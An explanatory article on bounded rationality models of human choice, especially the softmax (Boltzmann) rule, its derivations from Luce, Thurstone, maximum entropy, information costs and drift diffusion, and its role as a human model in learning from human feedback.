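# Bounded rationality models of human choice and their use in machine learning

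## What is bounded rationality, and what does the softmax rule say?

Bounded rationality is choice under limits of time, knowledge, attention or computation. People who choose under such limits often end up with less than the best option open to them, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists have built formal models of how they fall short. The models matter to machine learning because many systems learn what people want by watching what people do, or by asking them to compare things, and a system of that kind needs an assumption about how wants turn into choices. Most designers assume the softmax rule, under which a person picks better options more often than worse ones, but not every time. The rule has other names: Boltzmann rationality (after a formula of the same shape in physics), noisy rationality and, among economists, logit choice. It is still the standard model of human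 decision-making in the field, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its outputs.)

### Expected utility, and people who change their answers

Theories of choice usually begin with a person who makes no mistakes. A utility is a number for how much that person values an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

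V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If utility equals money, the gamble's expected utility is 5. With a two-thirds chance of losing, it would be 0, so a person who maximises expected utility prefers the even-chance gamble.

Nobody can observe a utility directly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The person must be able to rank all the gambles consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, and must not rate any gamble infinitely above another. The preferences must also satisfy independence, which means that if the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing each with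 the same third gamble in the same proportions does not reverse the preference. The resulting utilities have no natural zero or unit, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

A person like this always gives the same answer to the same question, except when there is an exact tie, but real people's answers vary. *Testing for Independence while Allowing for Probabilistic Choice* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2014) reproduces an early example from a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee. One participant could accept or refuse a bet with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize, and he faced each version of the bet fourteen times. He never accepted when the prize was 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, he accepted some of the time, and more often as the prize grew.

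Later experiments found the same thing on a larger scale. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed 155 attentive participants the same pairs of gambles four times in one session. On average, participants gave the same answer on any two showings of a pair 80.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. Keeping the questions in the same order made no difference, so shuffling them did not cause the inconsistency.

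Researchers disagree about why people give different answers to the same question. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked questions three times in a row and told participants beforehand about the repetition. Even then, 71% gave different answers to the same question (90% did when other questions came between the repeats), and most of those who switched said afterwards that they had meant to. Almost all the switching occurred on "hard" questions, in which neither lottery was clearly better. Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that many people randomise on purpose, as a kind of hedge. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, re-examined those data and found that the hard pairs were also the closest in utility, and that the set included no pairs of intermediate difficulty. The design therefore could not separate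 a taste for randomising from difficulty in telling two options apart. In their own experiments, which included many intermediate pairs, the difference in utility explained the inconsistency well, and when a coin flip cost money, people chose it only 4.5% of the time. Difficulty in telling options apart is the better-supported explanation of ordinary inconsistency, though neither side denies that some people will pay to have a coin decide for them.

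### Simon and satisficing

Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, had a different objection to the maximiser, whom he called "economic man". He argued that nobody could do the calculations. To maximise expected utility, a person has to know the options, foresee the possible outcomes of each, assign probabilities to those outcomes and rank them all. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in complex choices. In chess, for example, a stretch of sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for lines that ended in a clearly won position, Simon cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

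Simon proposed replacing the search for the best option with a search for one that is good enough. The person sets an aspiration level, the least they will settle for, looks at options one after another, and takes the first that reaches it. In Simon's example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or reject each before he sees the next, so he takes the first that meets his price. His aspiration level rises if good offers come easily and falls if they are scarce, so he does not usually hold out forever. By 1956 Simon was calling this satisficing. The phrase "bounded rationality" does not occur in the 1955 article and first appeared in 1957, as Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) point out in *Simon's bounded rationality*.

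In an appendix, Simon worked out what a perfectly rational seller would do. Each day, the seller's lowest acceptable price should equal what he can expect to get by refusing that day and setting prices optimally from the next day on. If the last day is fixed, one can compute these prices by working backwards from it. But the computation requires the probabilities of every possible offer on every remaining day, which hardly any seller knows. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers he receives until he gets one he accepts, without calculating any probabilities.

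Satisficing need not involve any randomness. The same seller, with the same aspiration level and the same sequence of offers, will sell to the same buyer every time, but he may well look erratic to an observer. Simon noted that when the order in which a person considers the options is hidden, as when a chess player looks for a winning move, no one has a theory that predicts which satisfactory option the person will find first. Some of what statisticians call random error is therefore orderly behaviour whose causes they cannot see. Simon also distinguished the options available to a person from the smaller set the person considers, and an observer may be wrong about which options are in that smaller set.

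### Noise and bias

People can fall short of their best option through noise or bias, and the two need different treatment. Suppose a mug is worth $6 to its owner. If she sells it for $5 one day and turns down $7 the next, her error is noise, because it changes from one occasion to another with no steady direction. If she asks $12 every time, merely because she already owns the mug, her error is bias. An observer who sees enough of her choices can average out noise but not bias, so when her error is bias, more data will only make the observer more confident in a wrong estimate of what the mug is worth to her.

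Psychologists have measured several biases of this sort. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. A more recent meta-analysis, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a mean ratio of 1.97 and a median of 1.69. People also treat probabilities below about one third as larger than they are, and higher probabilities as smaller.

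The experiment by Spicer and colleagues shows that noise can fall while bias remains. Over the four rounds, participants' choices became more consistent but came no closer to the gambles with the higher expected value. Participants moved towards simple rules of thumb instead, so their greater consistency was not a sign of better judgement.

Loomes and Pogrebna tested the separation more sharply by asking people to choose between a sure £30 and an 80% chance of £40, and also between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £40. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so the independence condition requires the same preference in both. People commonly take the sure £30 in the first and the 20% chance of £40 in the second. Random error around expected utility could partly explain this, since a person whose answers vary more in one choice than in the other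 will produce lopsided results. But the smaller prize at which the person is equally likely to choose either option should be the same in both choices. Loomes and Pogrebna varied that prize from £16 to £36, repeated each question four times, and found that random error could not account for the pattern in most of the people who departed from independence.

Calling a steady tendency a bias assumes that the person would rather not have it, which is not always clear. The decision theorist Peter Wakker has described a view on which people understand the stated probabilities but prefer to act on weighted ones. On that view, the weighting is part of what they want, and correcting for it would misrepresent their preferences.

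### The softmax rule

The softmax rule is a model of noise. Write u(a) for the utility of option a and P(a) for the probability that the person picks it. Then

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b))

where the sum runs over every option b in the choice set, meaning the options the person is taken to have been choosing among. The rationality parameter β is zero or a positive number. To apply the rule, multiply each utility by β, take the exponential, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

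If three options have utilities 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials at β = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the choice probabilities in the middle row below.

| | Utility 2 | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| β = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| β = 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

At β = 0, utilities have no influence on the choice. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, and the softmax chooser approaches economic man. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) therefore describes β as a measure of how good an optimiser the person is. The measure is very coarse, because it combines haste, distraction, a poor grasp of the options and an observer's ignorance of the person's reasons in one number.

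All three probabilities share a denominator, so it cancels when one option is compared with another:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β(u(a) − u(b)))

The odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their utilities. Each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds by 2.72 at β = 1 and by about 20 at β = 3. In a choice between two options with utilities 2 and 1.9, the probabilities at β = 1 are 52.5% and 47.5%. The odds between two options also stay the same whatever other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Several separate sets of assumptions lead to the exponential form, so there are reasons to use it beyond convenience.

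### What a value of β means

Multiplying all the utilities in the example by ten, to get 20, 10 and 0, and dividing β by ten leaves every product βu unchanged, and so every probability. No amount of choice data could distinguish the two descriptions. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) states the general result that choice data identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so a claim about the right value of β is meaningless until someone fixes the scale.

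The name "rationality parameter" can mislead, because a fitted β doesn't by itself show how carefully a person chooses. Suppose Anna's choices fit utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 3, and Ben's fit the same utilities with β = 1. Anna may be the more careful chooser, or she may be exactly as careless as Ben and care three times as much about the outcome. The rule makes the same predictions either way. Distinguishing the two explanations requires information beyond the choices, such as a task in which the experimenter knows what each outcome is worth to the person. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β for the people who label training data requires a calibration reward whose values are already known. Without one, researchers usually set β = 1, so any difference in how carefully people choose appears in the scale of the learned utilities.

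Values of β can be compared when utilities are on the same scale. If Anna chooses among the same options when rested and when tired, and her preferences have not changed, a β half as large when she is tired means she chooses less reliably then.

### A fixed rate of error

In a simpler model of mistakes, the person picks at random from the whole set a fixed fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best option. Reinforcement learning researchers call this ε-greedy choice. When ε is one half, the person has a 67% chance of choosing the best of the three options, the same as under softmax at β = 1. The other two options have a 17% chance each, compared with 24% and 9% under softmax.

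A fixed error rate makes a slightly worse option as likely to be chosen as a much worse one. The error rate also stays the same however much better the best option is. This does not fit Mosteller and Nogee's gambler, who accepted bets more often as the prize grew, or the evidence of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues that people are least consistent near indifference. Removing an option can also change the odds between those that remain. With all three options available, the two worse ones are equally likely. If the best one is removed, the option with utility 1 becomes the favourite, with odds of 3 to 1 over the option with utility 0, although neither option has changed. Pitis uses this distortion to distinguish a fixed error rate from softmax, where the odds are 2.72 to 1 both before and after the removal.

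When β is high, softmax makes gross mistakes too unlikely. In the three-option example, it gives the worst option a probability of 0.2% at β = 3, and this approaches zero as β rises, but real people sometimes misread a question or press the wrong key. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a mixture that allows for such mistakes, in which the labeller follows the softmax rule 90% of the time and answers at random the other 10%. At β = 3, the mixture raises the worst option's probability to about 3.5%.

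### Choices that lead to other choices

Many of the choices a machine might learn from come in sequences, where the value of an action depends on what it leads to. Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states a person can be in, the actions they can take, transition probabilities for the state that follows each action, a reward function, and a discount rate γ that determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The reward function plays the role of utility in sequential problems. It assigns a number to each state and action, and the person adds up these numbers over time. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

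Simon's house seller fits this description well. Say he has two days left and today's offer is $15,000. Tomorrow's offer is equally likely to be $13,000 or $19,000, and he will have to take it. The state is the day and the current offer, and the actions are to accept or refuse. Accepting brings a reward of 15 (in thousands of dollars) and ends the sale. Refusing brings no reward today and leads to a state worth 16 on average.

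The Q-value of an action puts these parts together. It is the total reward the person can expect from taking the action and then carrying on in some specified way:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

If the seller does not mind waiting, γ is 1, and the Q-values are 15 for accepting and 16 for refusing. In the sequential form of the softmax rule β multiplies Q-values where it used to multiply utilities, and π(a | s) stands for the probability of action a in state s:

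π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

With β = 1, the seller refuses 73% of the time. As before, this result depends on the scale. If the Q-values are in single dollars rather than thousands, they differ by 1,000, and a seller with β = 1 practically never errs. Keeping the refusal rate at 73% in dollars requires β = 0.001. The discount rate matters too. At γ = 0.9, the Q-value of refusing falls to 14.4, and the seller accepts 65% of the time.

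The words "in some specified way" leave open how to value an option that leads to further choices. If we go back one more day, the seller will face the $13,000 or $19,000 draw tomorrow and, if he refuses, again the day after. By refusing today, he can expect $17,500 if he will choose perfectly tomorrow, or about $17,360 if he will choose by the softmax rule and allows for his own mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) uses the second calculation for its simulated Boltzmann planner. A planner is the whole procedure, mistakes included, that turns a reward function into a policy. Pitis derives another version, in which having a choice is valuable in itself, and refusing is worth about $17,550. These differences are small, but they grow with longer sequences and lower β, and two researchers who both write "Boltzmann-rational" may not mean quite the same model.

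### Why a learner needs a human model

Suppose a machine observes the seller accept $15,000 on his second-to-last day and must infer whether he is patient (γ = 1) or in a hurry (γ = 0.9). The acceptance is evidence only in combination with a human model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. If the seller never errs, the acceptance proves that he is in a hurry, because a patient man would have refused. If he follows the softmax rule with β = 1, a patient man accepts 27% of the time and a hurried one 65%, so the acceptance favours hurry by about 2.4 to 1, and a learner can combine it with other evidence by Bayes' rule. At β = 0 both men accept half the time, so the machine learns nothing. If he is a satisficer with his bar at $15,000, the machine learns that the offer reached the bar, but very little about his patience. If he reliably takes the worse of his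 two options, the acceptance shows that he is patient. Because the conclusion depends on the human model, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) holds that accurately inferring people's preferences and values takes richer models of bounded rationality than the softmax rule.

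## Why this formula and not another?

Softmax is one of many rules under which people choose better options more often. For example, a person could choose in direct proportion to utility, so that they picked an option twice as often if it was worth twice as much. The case for the exponential rests on a handful of derivations that psychologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists have worked out since the 1920s. They all arrive at the same formula from different assumptions, which concern how people perceive options, how much effort thinking takes, how an artificial agent should choose, or how much an observer knows.

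### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that narrowing a choice should not disturb the relative appeal of what remains. Say a diner orders soup on 20% of visits, salad on 10% and a main course on the rest. If the kitchen runs out of main courses, Luce's axiom implies that the diner will still order soup twice as often as salad. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, write the axiom as a product:

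P(a from M) = P(a from M′) × P(something in M′ from M)

Here M is a menu, and M′ is a smaller menu taken from M that still includes a. For the soup, 20% is two thirds of 30%.

From this form it takes one line to reach a choice rule. Let M be the menu of all the options, and let the scale value v(a) be the probability of choosing a from it. Dividing both sides by the last term gives

P(a from M′) = v(a) / Σ v(b)

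where the sum runs over the options in M′. The odds between two options are therefore v(a)/v(b) on every menu that contains both, which is IIA. The argument assumes that every option has some chance of being picked.

Because v(a) is positive, we can write Luce's rule as softmax by defining u(a) as the logarithm of v(a), but this only relabels the scale values. The exponential in softmax is a substantive assumption when the utilities come from somewhere else, such as a person's preferences among gambles. Choosing in direct proportion to those utilities would also satisfy Luce's axiom, and the odds between utilities of 20 and 10 would then be 2 to 1, the same as between utilities of 2 and 1.

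A second assumption, that the odds must depend only on the difference between the two utilities, rules this out. Pitis justifies it on the grounds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no natural zero. Adding 100 to all of them describes the same preferences, but it would change the proportional chooser's odds from 2 to 1 (20 against 10) to 1.09 to 1 (120 against 110).

Now write ψ(d) for the odds of choosing one option over another when its utility is higher by d. Take three options, with a worth d₁ more than b, and b worth d₂ more than c. The odds of a over c are the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c, so

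ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

If a gap of one unit gives odds of r, then a gap of two units gives odds of r², and a gap of half a unit gives odds of √r. As long as a bigger gap always means higher odds, the values in between are also determined, so ψ(d) must be r to the power d. This equals exp(βd), where β is the natural logarithm of r.

The chain of reasoning needs at least three options. With only two, any increasing function of the gap between their values works, provided the two probabilities add up to one. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that Luce's axiom imposes no restriction on a single pair, because the only smaller menus contain one option and so involve no choice. Data from several overlapping pairs can still contradict the rule. For example, under the rule, someone who picks a over b at 2 to 1 and b over c at 3 to 1 must pick a over c at 6 to 1.

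### Noise in the utilities

The oldest derivation comes from the study of perception. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone was studying how people compare things such as the loudness of tones. He supposed that each object produces an inner impression, equal to a fixed value plus random noise, and that the person picks the object with the strongest impression at that moment. Economists call models of this type random utility models. Thurstone assumed that the noise follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution, which leads to the rule now called probit. He was not firmly attached to this assumption and suggested that others might try triangular distributions.

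Probit and softmax are hard to tell apart when people choose between pairs. In the example above, softmax gives an 85.7% chance of choosing a over c, while probit, given the same two starting probabilities, gives 86.5%. According to *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977), Luce printed a table of such comparisons in 1959 and found the predictions almost identical.

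To get softmax exactly, the noise has to follow a different distribution, the Gumbel or double exponential. It is bell-shaped with a long tail on the right, and the probability that it falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The proof, which Yellott credits to Holman and Marley, can be pictured as a race between alarm clocks, where each option has a clock that rings at random, exp(u) times an hour on average. If the noise is Gumbel, picking the option with the highest noisy utility is equivalent to picking the option whose clock rings first. For utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the clocks ring an average of 7.39, 2.72 and 1 times an hour, or 11.11 times in total. The chance that the clock for the option with utility 2 rings before the others is 7.39 out of 11.11, or 67%, exactly as under softmax at β = 1. Other values of β correspond to wider or narrower noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.28/β.

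For choices between pairs of options, Yellott showed that other distributions besides Holman and Marley's Gumbel also reproduce softmax, though none of them is at all natural. But once an experiment covers a set of three options and every pair within it, only Gumbel noise reproduces softmax, provided that the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. Yellott in 1971 and Daniel McFadden in 1974 had separately proved versions of this with extra technical conditions. Yellott also conjectured that three options would be enough to identify any noise distribution, but he later constructed two different distributions that no three-option experiment can distinguish. This counterexample does not affect the result about Gumbel noise.

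Yellott argued for Gumbel noise with an example about drinks. Someone may take one item from a tray holding a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. On another occasion the tray holds ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should be the same both times, and in a Thurstone model that happens only if the noise is Gumbel. The highest of ten Gumbel draws has the same spread as a single draw and is only shifted upwards, by the same amount for every drink. The highest of many normal draws varies less as the number of draws grows, so under probit a large enough tray would make the person almost certain to choose their favourite drink.

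This assumption is weaker than IIA, which makes the result more impressive, but it still only constrains choice probabilities and doesn't describe how the chooser thinks. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) complain that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for the noise to take this form. Pitis mentions one possible reason. Gumbel distributions arise as the limit for the largest of many random draws, so a mind that repeatedly takes the best of several noisy estimates might have roughly Gumbel errors. No one has yet made that argument precise for sequences of decisions.

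### What an observer can assume

The maximum-entropy derivation needs no theory of the person at all. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes used it to rebuild statistical mechanics as a theory of inference. He argued that an observer who knows only a few averages should adopt the most spread-out probabilities that agree with them, since choosing anything narrower would mean assuming knowledge the observer doesn't have.

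An observer might know that a person's options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and that the person gets 1.575 on average. Many patterns of choice fit these facts. The table gives three, with entropies calculated with natural logarithms.

| | Utility 2 | Utility 1 | Utility 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.83 |
| Random choice 42% of the time, otherwise the best | 72% | 14% | 14% | 0.79 |
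| Never the middle option | 79% | 0% | 21% | 0.52 |

Softmax has the highest entropy of these patterns and of all others with the same average utility. We can show this by maximising entropy with a Lagrange multiplier β on the average utility constraint. At the maximum, log p(a) must equal βu(a) plus a constant, so p(a) is proportional to exp(βu(a)). Requiring a higher average utility gives a higher β. For instance, an average of 1.948 corresponds to β = 3.

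The required average only slightly resembles a satisficing threshold, so the resemblance is little reason to conclude that softmax formalises Simon's idea. Simon's house seller judges each offer separately, whereas the constraint here applies to an average over many choices and leaves open how the person makes any of them.

The derivation also covers only one menu at a time. A person might fall short of the best option by the same average amount, say 0.425, on every menu. When the options are worth 2, 1 and 0, this shortfall gives β = 1, and the odds of choosing the middle option over the worst are 2.72 to 1. Without the best option, the same shortfall means choosing the better of the remaining two 57.5% of the time, at odds of 1.35 to 1. So a person with a constant average shortfall violates IIA, even though the maximum-entropy rule is softmax on each menu. Deriving the usual model from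 maximum entropy requires the further assumption that β stays the same when the menu changes.

### The price of information

A closely related calculation lets us interpret softmax in terms of the chooser's thinking. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) models a decision as starting from a prior p₀, the probabilities that the person would choose each option without thinking. Thinking shifts those probabilities towards better options, but this takes effort.

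Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of narrowing a set of possibilities depends only on the probability p of ending up in the narrower set, rises as p falls, and adds up over stages. Narrowing eight equally likely possibilities down to one must then have the same total cost as halving them three times. Since probabilities multiply from stage to stage while costs add, and only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, the cost has to be −(1/β) log p. They compare this to a gas, where the work needed to squeeze a single molecule into a fraction p of its box is also proportional to −log p.

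A person who weighs utility against this cost maximises what physicists would recognise as a (negative) free energy difference:

Σ p(a)u(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a))

and the best choice of p is

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βu(a)) / Σ p₀(b) exp(βu(b))

If p₀ is the same for every option, it cancels and leaves the softmax rule. Otherwise, habit also affects the choice. A regular customer who isn't thinking might order the third dish eight times out of ten and each of the other two once. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the three dishes and β = 1, thinking lowers the probability of the third dish to 44%, but it remains the most likely order, ahead of the best dish at 41%. As β falls to zero, the customer follows habit alone, whereas under plain softmax the customer would choose at random.

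*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple procedure for choosing this way. The chooser draws an option at random from the prior and accepts it with probability exp(β(u − u*)), where u is the option's utility and u* is an aspiration level, normally the highest utility attainable. If the chooser rejects the option, they draw again. With equal priors, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the acceptance probabilities are 100%, 37% and 14%, and the accepted options follow the softmax rule exactly. This resembles Simon's seller much more closely, since the chooser inspects options one at a time and stops at one that is good enough. In a simulation with a million options, the number the chooser inspected rose roughly in proportion to β. Enlarging the set did not change that number as long as the mix of good and bad options stayed the same.

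The weak point is the assumption that costs add across stages. Ortega and colleagues motivate the cost by random search, where hitting a target of probability 1/8 takes eight draws on average. But their measure of cost is the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is three. If each draw takes a second and the person cares about seconds, the cost is eight. That cost doesn't add across stages, because finding a half and then a quarter of that half takes an average of two plus four draws, or six. The logarithm is right for some resources, such as the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single something out, but not for time spent on random search.

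Questions are the resource in rational inattention, an approach that the economist Christopher Sims introduced. Matějka and McKay consider a firm that is hiring. It doesn't know how good the candidates are, but it can interview them for as long as it likes and ask whatever it likes before choosing. Each reduction in its uncertainty, measured by entropy, has a price λ per unit. The firm decides what to find out, finds it out, and hires the candidate who then looks best. Its hiring probabilities come out as

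P(a) = w(a) exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ w(b) exp(u(b)/λ)

so 1/λ plays the part of β. The weight w(a) looks like Ortega and Braun's prior, but the firm does not start with it. It is the overall probability of hiring that candidate, averaged over everything the firm thought possible beforehand, and it depends on the firm's own plan for gathering information. If the candidates look interchangeable on paper, the weights are equal and plain softmax results, whatever else the firm believed about them.

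On this account, β also depends on how much effort it takes to get information. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on behaviour as halving that effort, because a person with more at stake finds it worth looking harder. Choice data cannot separate caring more from choosing more carefully, and this account treats them as the same thing.

### Weighing evidence over time

In 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed the drift-diffusion model of choice between two options. In the model, evidence for one option or the other arrives moment by moment, and the person chooses when the balance reaches a threshold. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that the standard version generates logit choice probabilities.

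A version with separate steps shows why. At each step the evidence favours option A with a probability of 55% and option B with 45%. The person keeps a tally and chooses whichever option first gets five ahead. Every sequence of steps that ends with A five ahead has a mirror image, with every A and B swapped, that ends with B five ahead. The original contains five more steps for A than for B, so it is (55/45)⁵, or 2.73, times as probable as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the overall odds of choosing A are 2.73 to 1.

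Ratcliff's model shrinks the steps until the tally moves continuously. It has a drift, which is the average pull of the evidence, a threshold θ on either side, and noise with variance σ² per unit of time. If the drift is k times the difference in utilities, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))), where β = 2kθ/σ²

This is the softmax rule for two options. Unlike the other derivations, the model also predicts how long choices take, as the version with steps illustrates.

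| Chance that a step favours A | Threshold 5: A chosen | Threshold 5: average steps | Threshold 10: A chosen | Threshold 10: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25 | 50% | 100 |
| 55% | 73% | 23 | 88% | 76 |
| 65% | 96% | 15 | 99.8% | 33 |

Choices take longest when the options are close in utility, and a higher threshold makes choices more accurate but slower. Response times can therefore help explain why Anna's choices fitted β = 3 and Ben's fitted β = 1 with the same utilities. If Anna's β is higher because she is more cautious, her threshold is higher and she should be slower than Ben. If it is higher because she cares more, so that the same evidence moves her further toward a decision, she should be faster.

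The logistic shape still depends on the assumption that drift grows in direct proportion to the difference in utilities, which the arithmetic of tallies does not require. If drift grew with the square root of the difference, the model would work just as well, but its choice probabilities would not follow softmax. The derivation also covers only two options, where IIA imposes no constraint.

### Pitis's theorem

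All the derivations so far concern a single choice. Pitis looked for a justification of softmax for an artificial agent that makes choices in sequence, and found a conflict with expected utility theory. The independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that a gamble is worth the weighted average of its outcomes. Reinforcement learning researchers often value an agent's random choice above this average by adding a bonus for the entropy of its choices. Pitis therefore applies independence only to randomness that the world imposes, and writes separate axioms for the agent's own choices.

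There are two kinds of axiom, IIA and monotonicity, and each has a part about the policy and a part about value. Policy IIA, the condition already used with Luce, requires the odds between two actions to depend only on the difference in their Q-values. Value IIA requires the probability of an action to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed from the menu. The monotonicity axioms are milder. They require that a better action have a higher probability and that improving an action never make the menu worse.

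Policy IIA and monotonicity give softmax by Luce's functional equation, so the probabilities need nothing new. The rest of the proof finds what a menu is worth. Write f(p) for the value lost by removing an action that the agent chooses with probability p. One can build a menu of three actions by starting with a, adding b and then c, or by adding c and then b. Both routes must reach the same total. When b joins a alone, its probability is p(b)/(1 − p(c)), because policy IIA keeps the odds between a and b fixed. Hence

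f(p(b)/(1 − p(c))) + f(p(c)) = f(p(c)/(1 − p(b))) + f(p(b))

A simpler equation comes from menus of two. Together, the two equations leave only f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p). Adding the contributions up gives the value of the whole menu:

V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a))

This is called a log-sum-exp, and it equals the expected Q-value plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. For Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1, it comes to 2.41. Removing the worst action, which has a 9% chance of being chosen, would lower it by 0.09, and removing the best would lower it by 1.09.

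Menus of two actions are not enough here either. Their equation fixes only the difference between f(p) and f(1 − p), so one could add to f any function that has the same value at p and 1 − p without changing that difference. Ruling out those additions requires a third action, which creates two routes to the same menu.

Pitis acknowledges that value IIA is a strong assumption and that the formula depends heavily on it. Without it, an agent could follow the softmax policy but value its menus in some other way, such as by the plain average of what it gets. The average violates value IIA. If all the actions on a menu are equally good, removing one loses nothing, whether the menu has two actions or ten, yet the probability of that action is 50% in the first case and 10% in the second. Another alternative is Ortega and Braun's free energy. The three valuations differ a good deal, even when the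 probabilities are identical (β = 1, with equal priors within each menu for the free energy).

| | Options worth 2 and 1 | Options worth 2, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility obtained | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Average utility less the cost of information | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| Log-sum-exp | 2.31 | 2.41 |

Adding a useless option makes the chooser worse off on the first two measures, because the chooser might pick it by mistake. On Pitis's measure it makes the chooser better off, and the menu is worth more than the best option on it. That can make sense for an agent designed to value keeping its options open, but it is an odd account of someone who orders the wrong dish by mistake. Pitis assumes that having a choice is valuable and doesn't claim to explain why. The difference between the measures matters in sequential problems, where the value of a later menu affects earlier choices through the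 soft Bellman equation.

### How much does the agreement prove?

Pitis takes the fact that so many derivations arrive at the softmax form as evidence that it is structurally important. That evidence is weakened because the derivations are less independent than their number suggests.

Luce and Pitis assume IIA, and Yellott assumes a weaker, related condition in his argument about drinks. IIA does not appear in the entropy derivations, but their logarithm comes from the rule that penalties add when probabilities multiply. This is the reverse of Luce's equation, in which odds multiply when utility differences add. IIA can fail if another measure of spread replaces Shannon's entropy. For example, if the penalty for concentrating on one option rises with the squares of the probabilities, the best policy for utilities of 2, 1 and 0 can be 75%, 25% and 0%. Without the best option, the other two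 get 75% and 25%, so the odds between them have changed. Pitis tested a family of such measures, each with 500 random sets of extra options, and only Shannon's entropy kept the odds between two fixed options constant. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki had proved in 2015 that, within a broad class of penalties that are summed over the options, choosing Shannon's entropy is equivalent to assuming IIA.

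Rational inattention is a partial exception. Matějka and McKay show that their rule is equivalent to two weakened forms of IIA, again with at least three options that the person sometimes picks. One requires that, on a fixed menu, the odds between two actions stay the same when only the payoff of a third changes. Adding an option to the menu can change what the person decides to find out, which can shift all the weights. It can even make an existing option more likely to be chosen, which no random utility model allows. A person who knows that two options are duplicates will ignore one of them. Of the derivations, this one takes the most account of what the chooser knows, and it supports plain softmax only when the options look alike before the person gathers any information.

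The derivations also differ in purpose. Luce, Thurstone and Ratcliff were trying to describe human choice. Pitis's axioms explicitly prescribe how an agent should choose, and a person may well violate them. Maximum entropy is a rule for the observer, who maximises entropy for a given average utility to estimate what someone will do. Ortega and Braun point out that the same mathematics also models the person deciding, who maximises average utility with a limit on information. Random utility can also be read either way, since the noise may be in the person's head, as Thurstone thought, or may stand for reasons that the person has and the observer cannot see.

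Each of these readings implies that different things would change β. Under maximum entropy, if an observer learns that a commuter who sometimes walks and sometimes takes the bus does the latter when it rains, the observer's β for her should rise, although nothing about her has changed. If β reflects her evidence threshold, it should fall when she is in a hurry. If it reflects the effort of acquiring information, her choices should become more reliable when more is at stake. Experiments can check the last two predictions. No experiment on the commuter could refute maximum entropy, because a bad prediction would only mean that the observer was missing a relevant fact.

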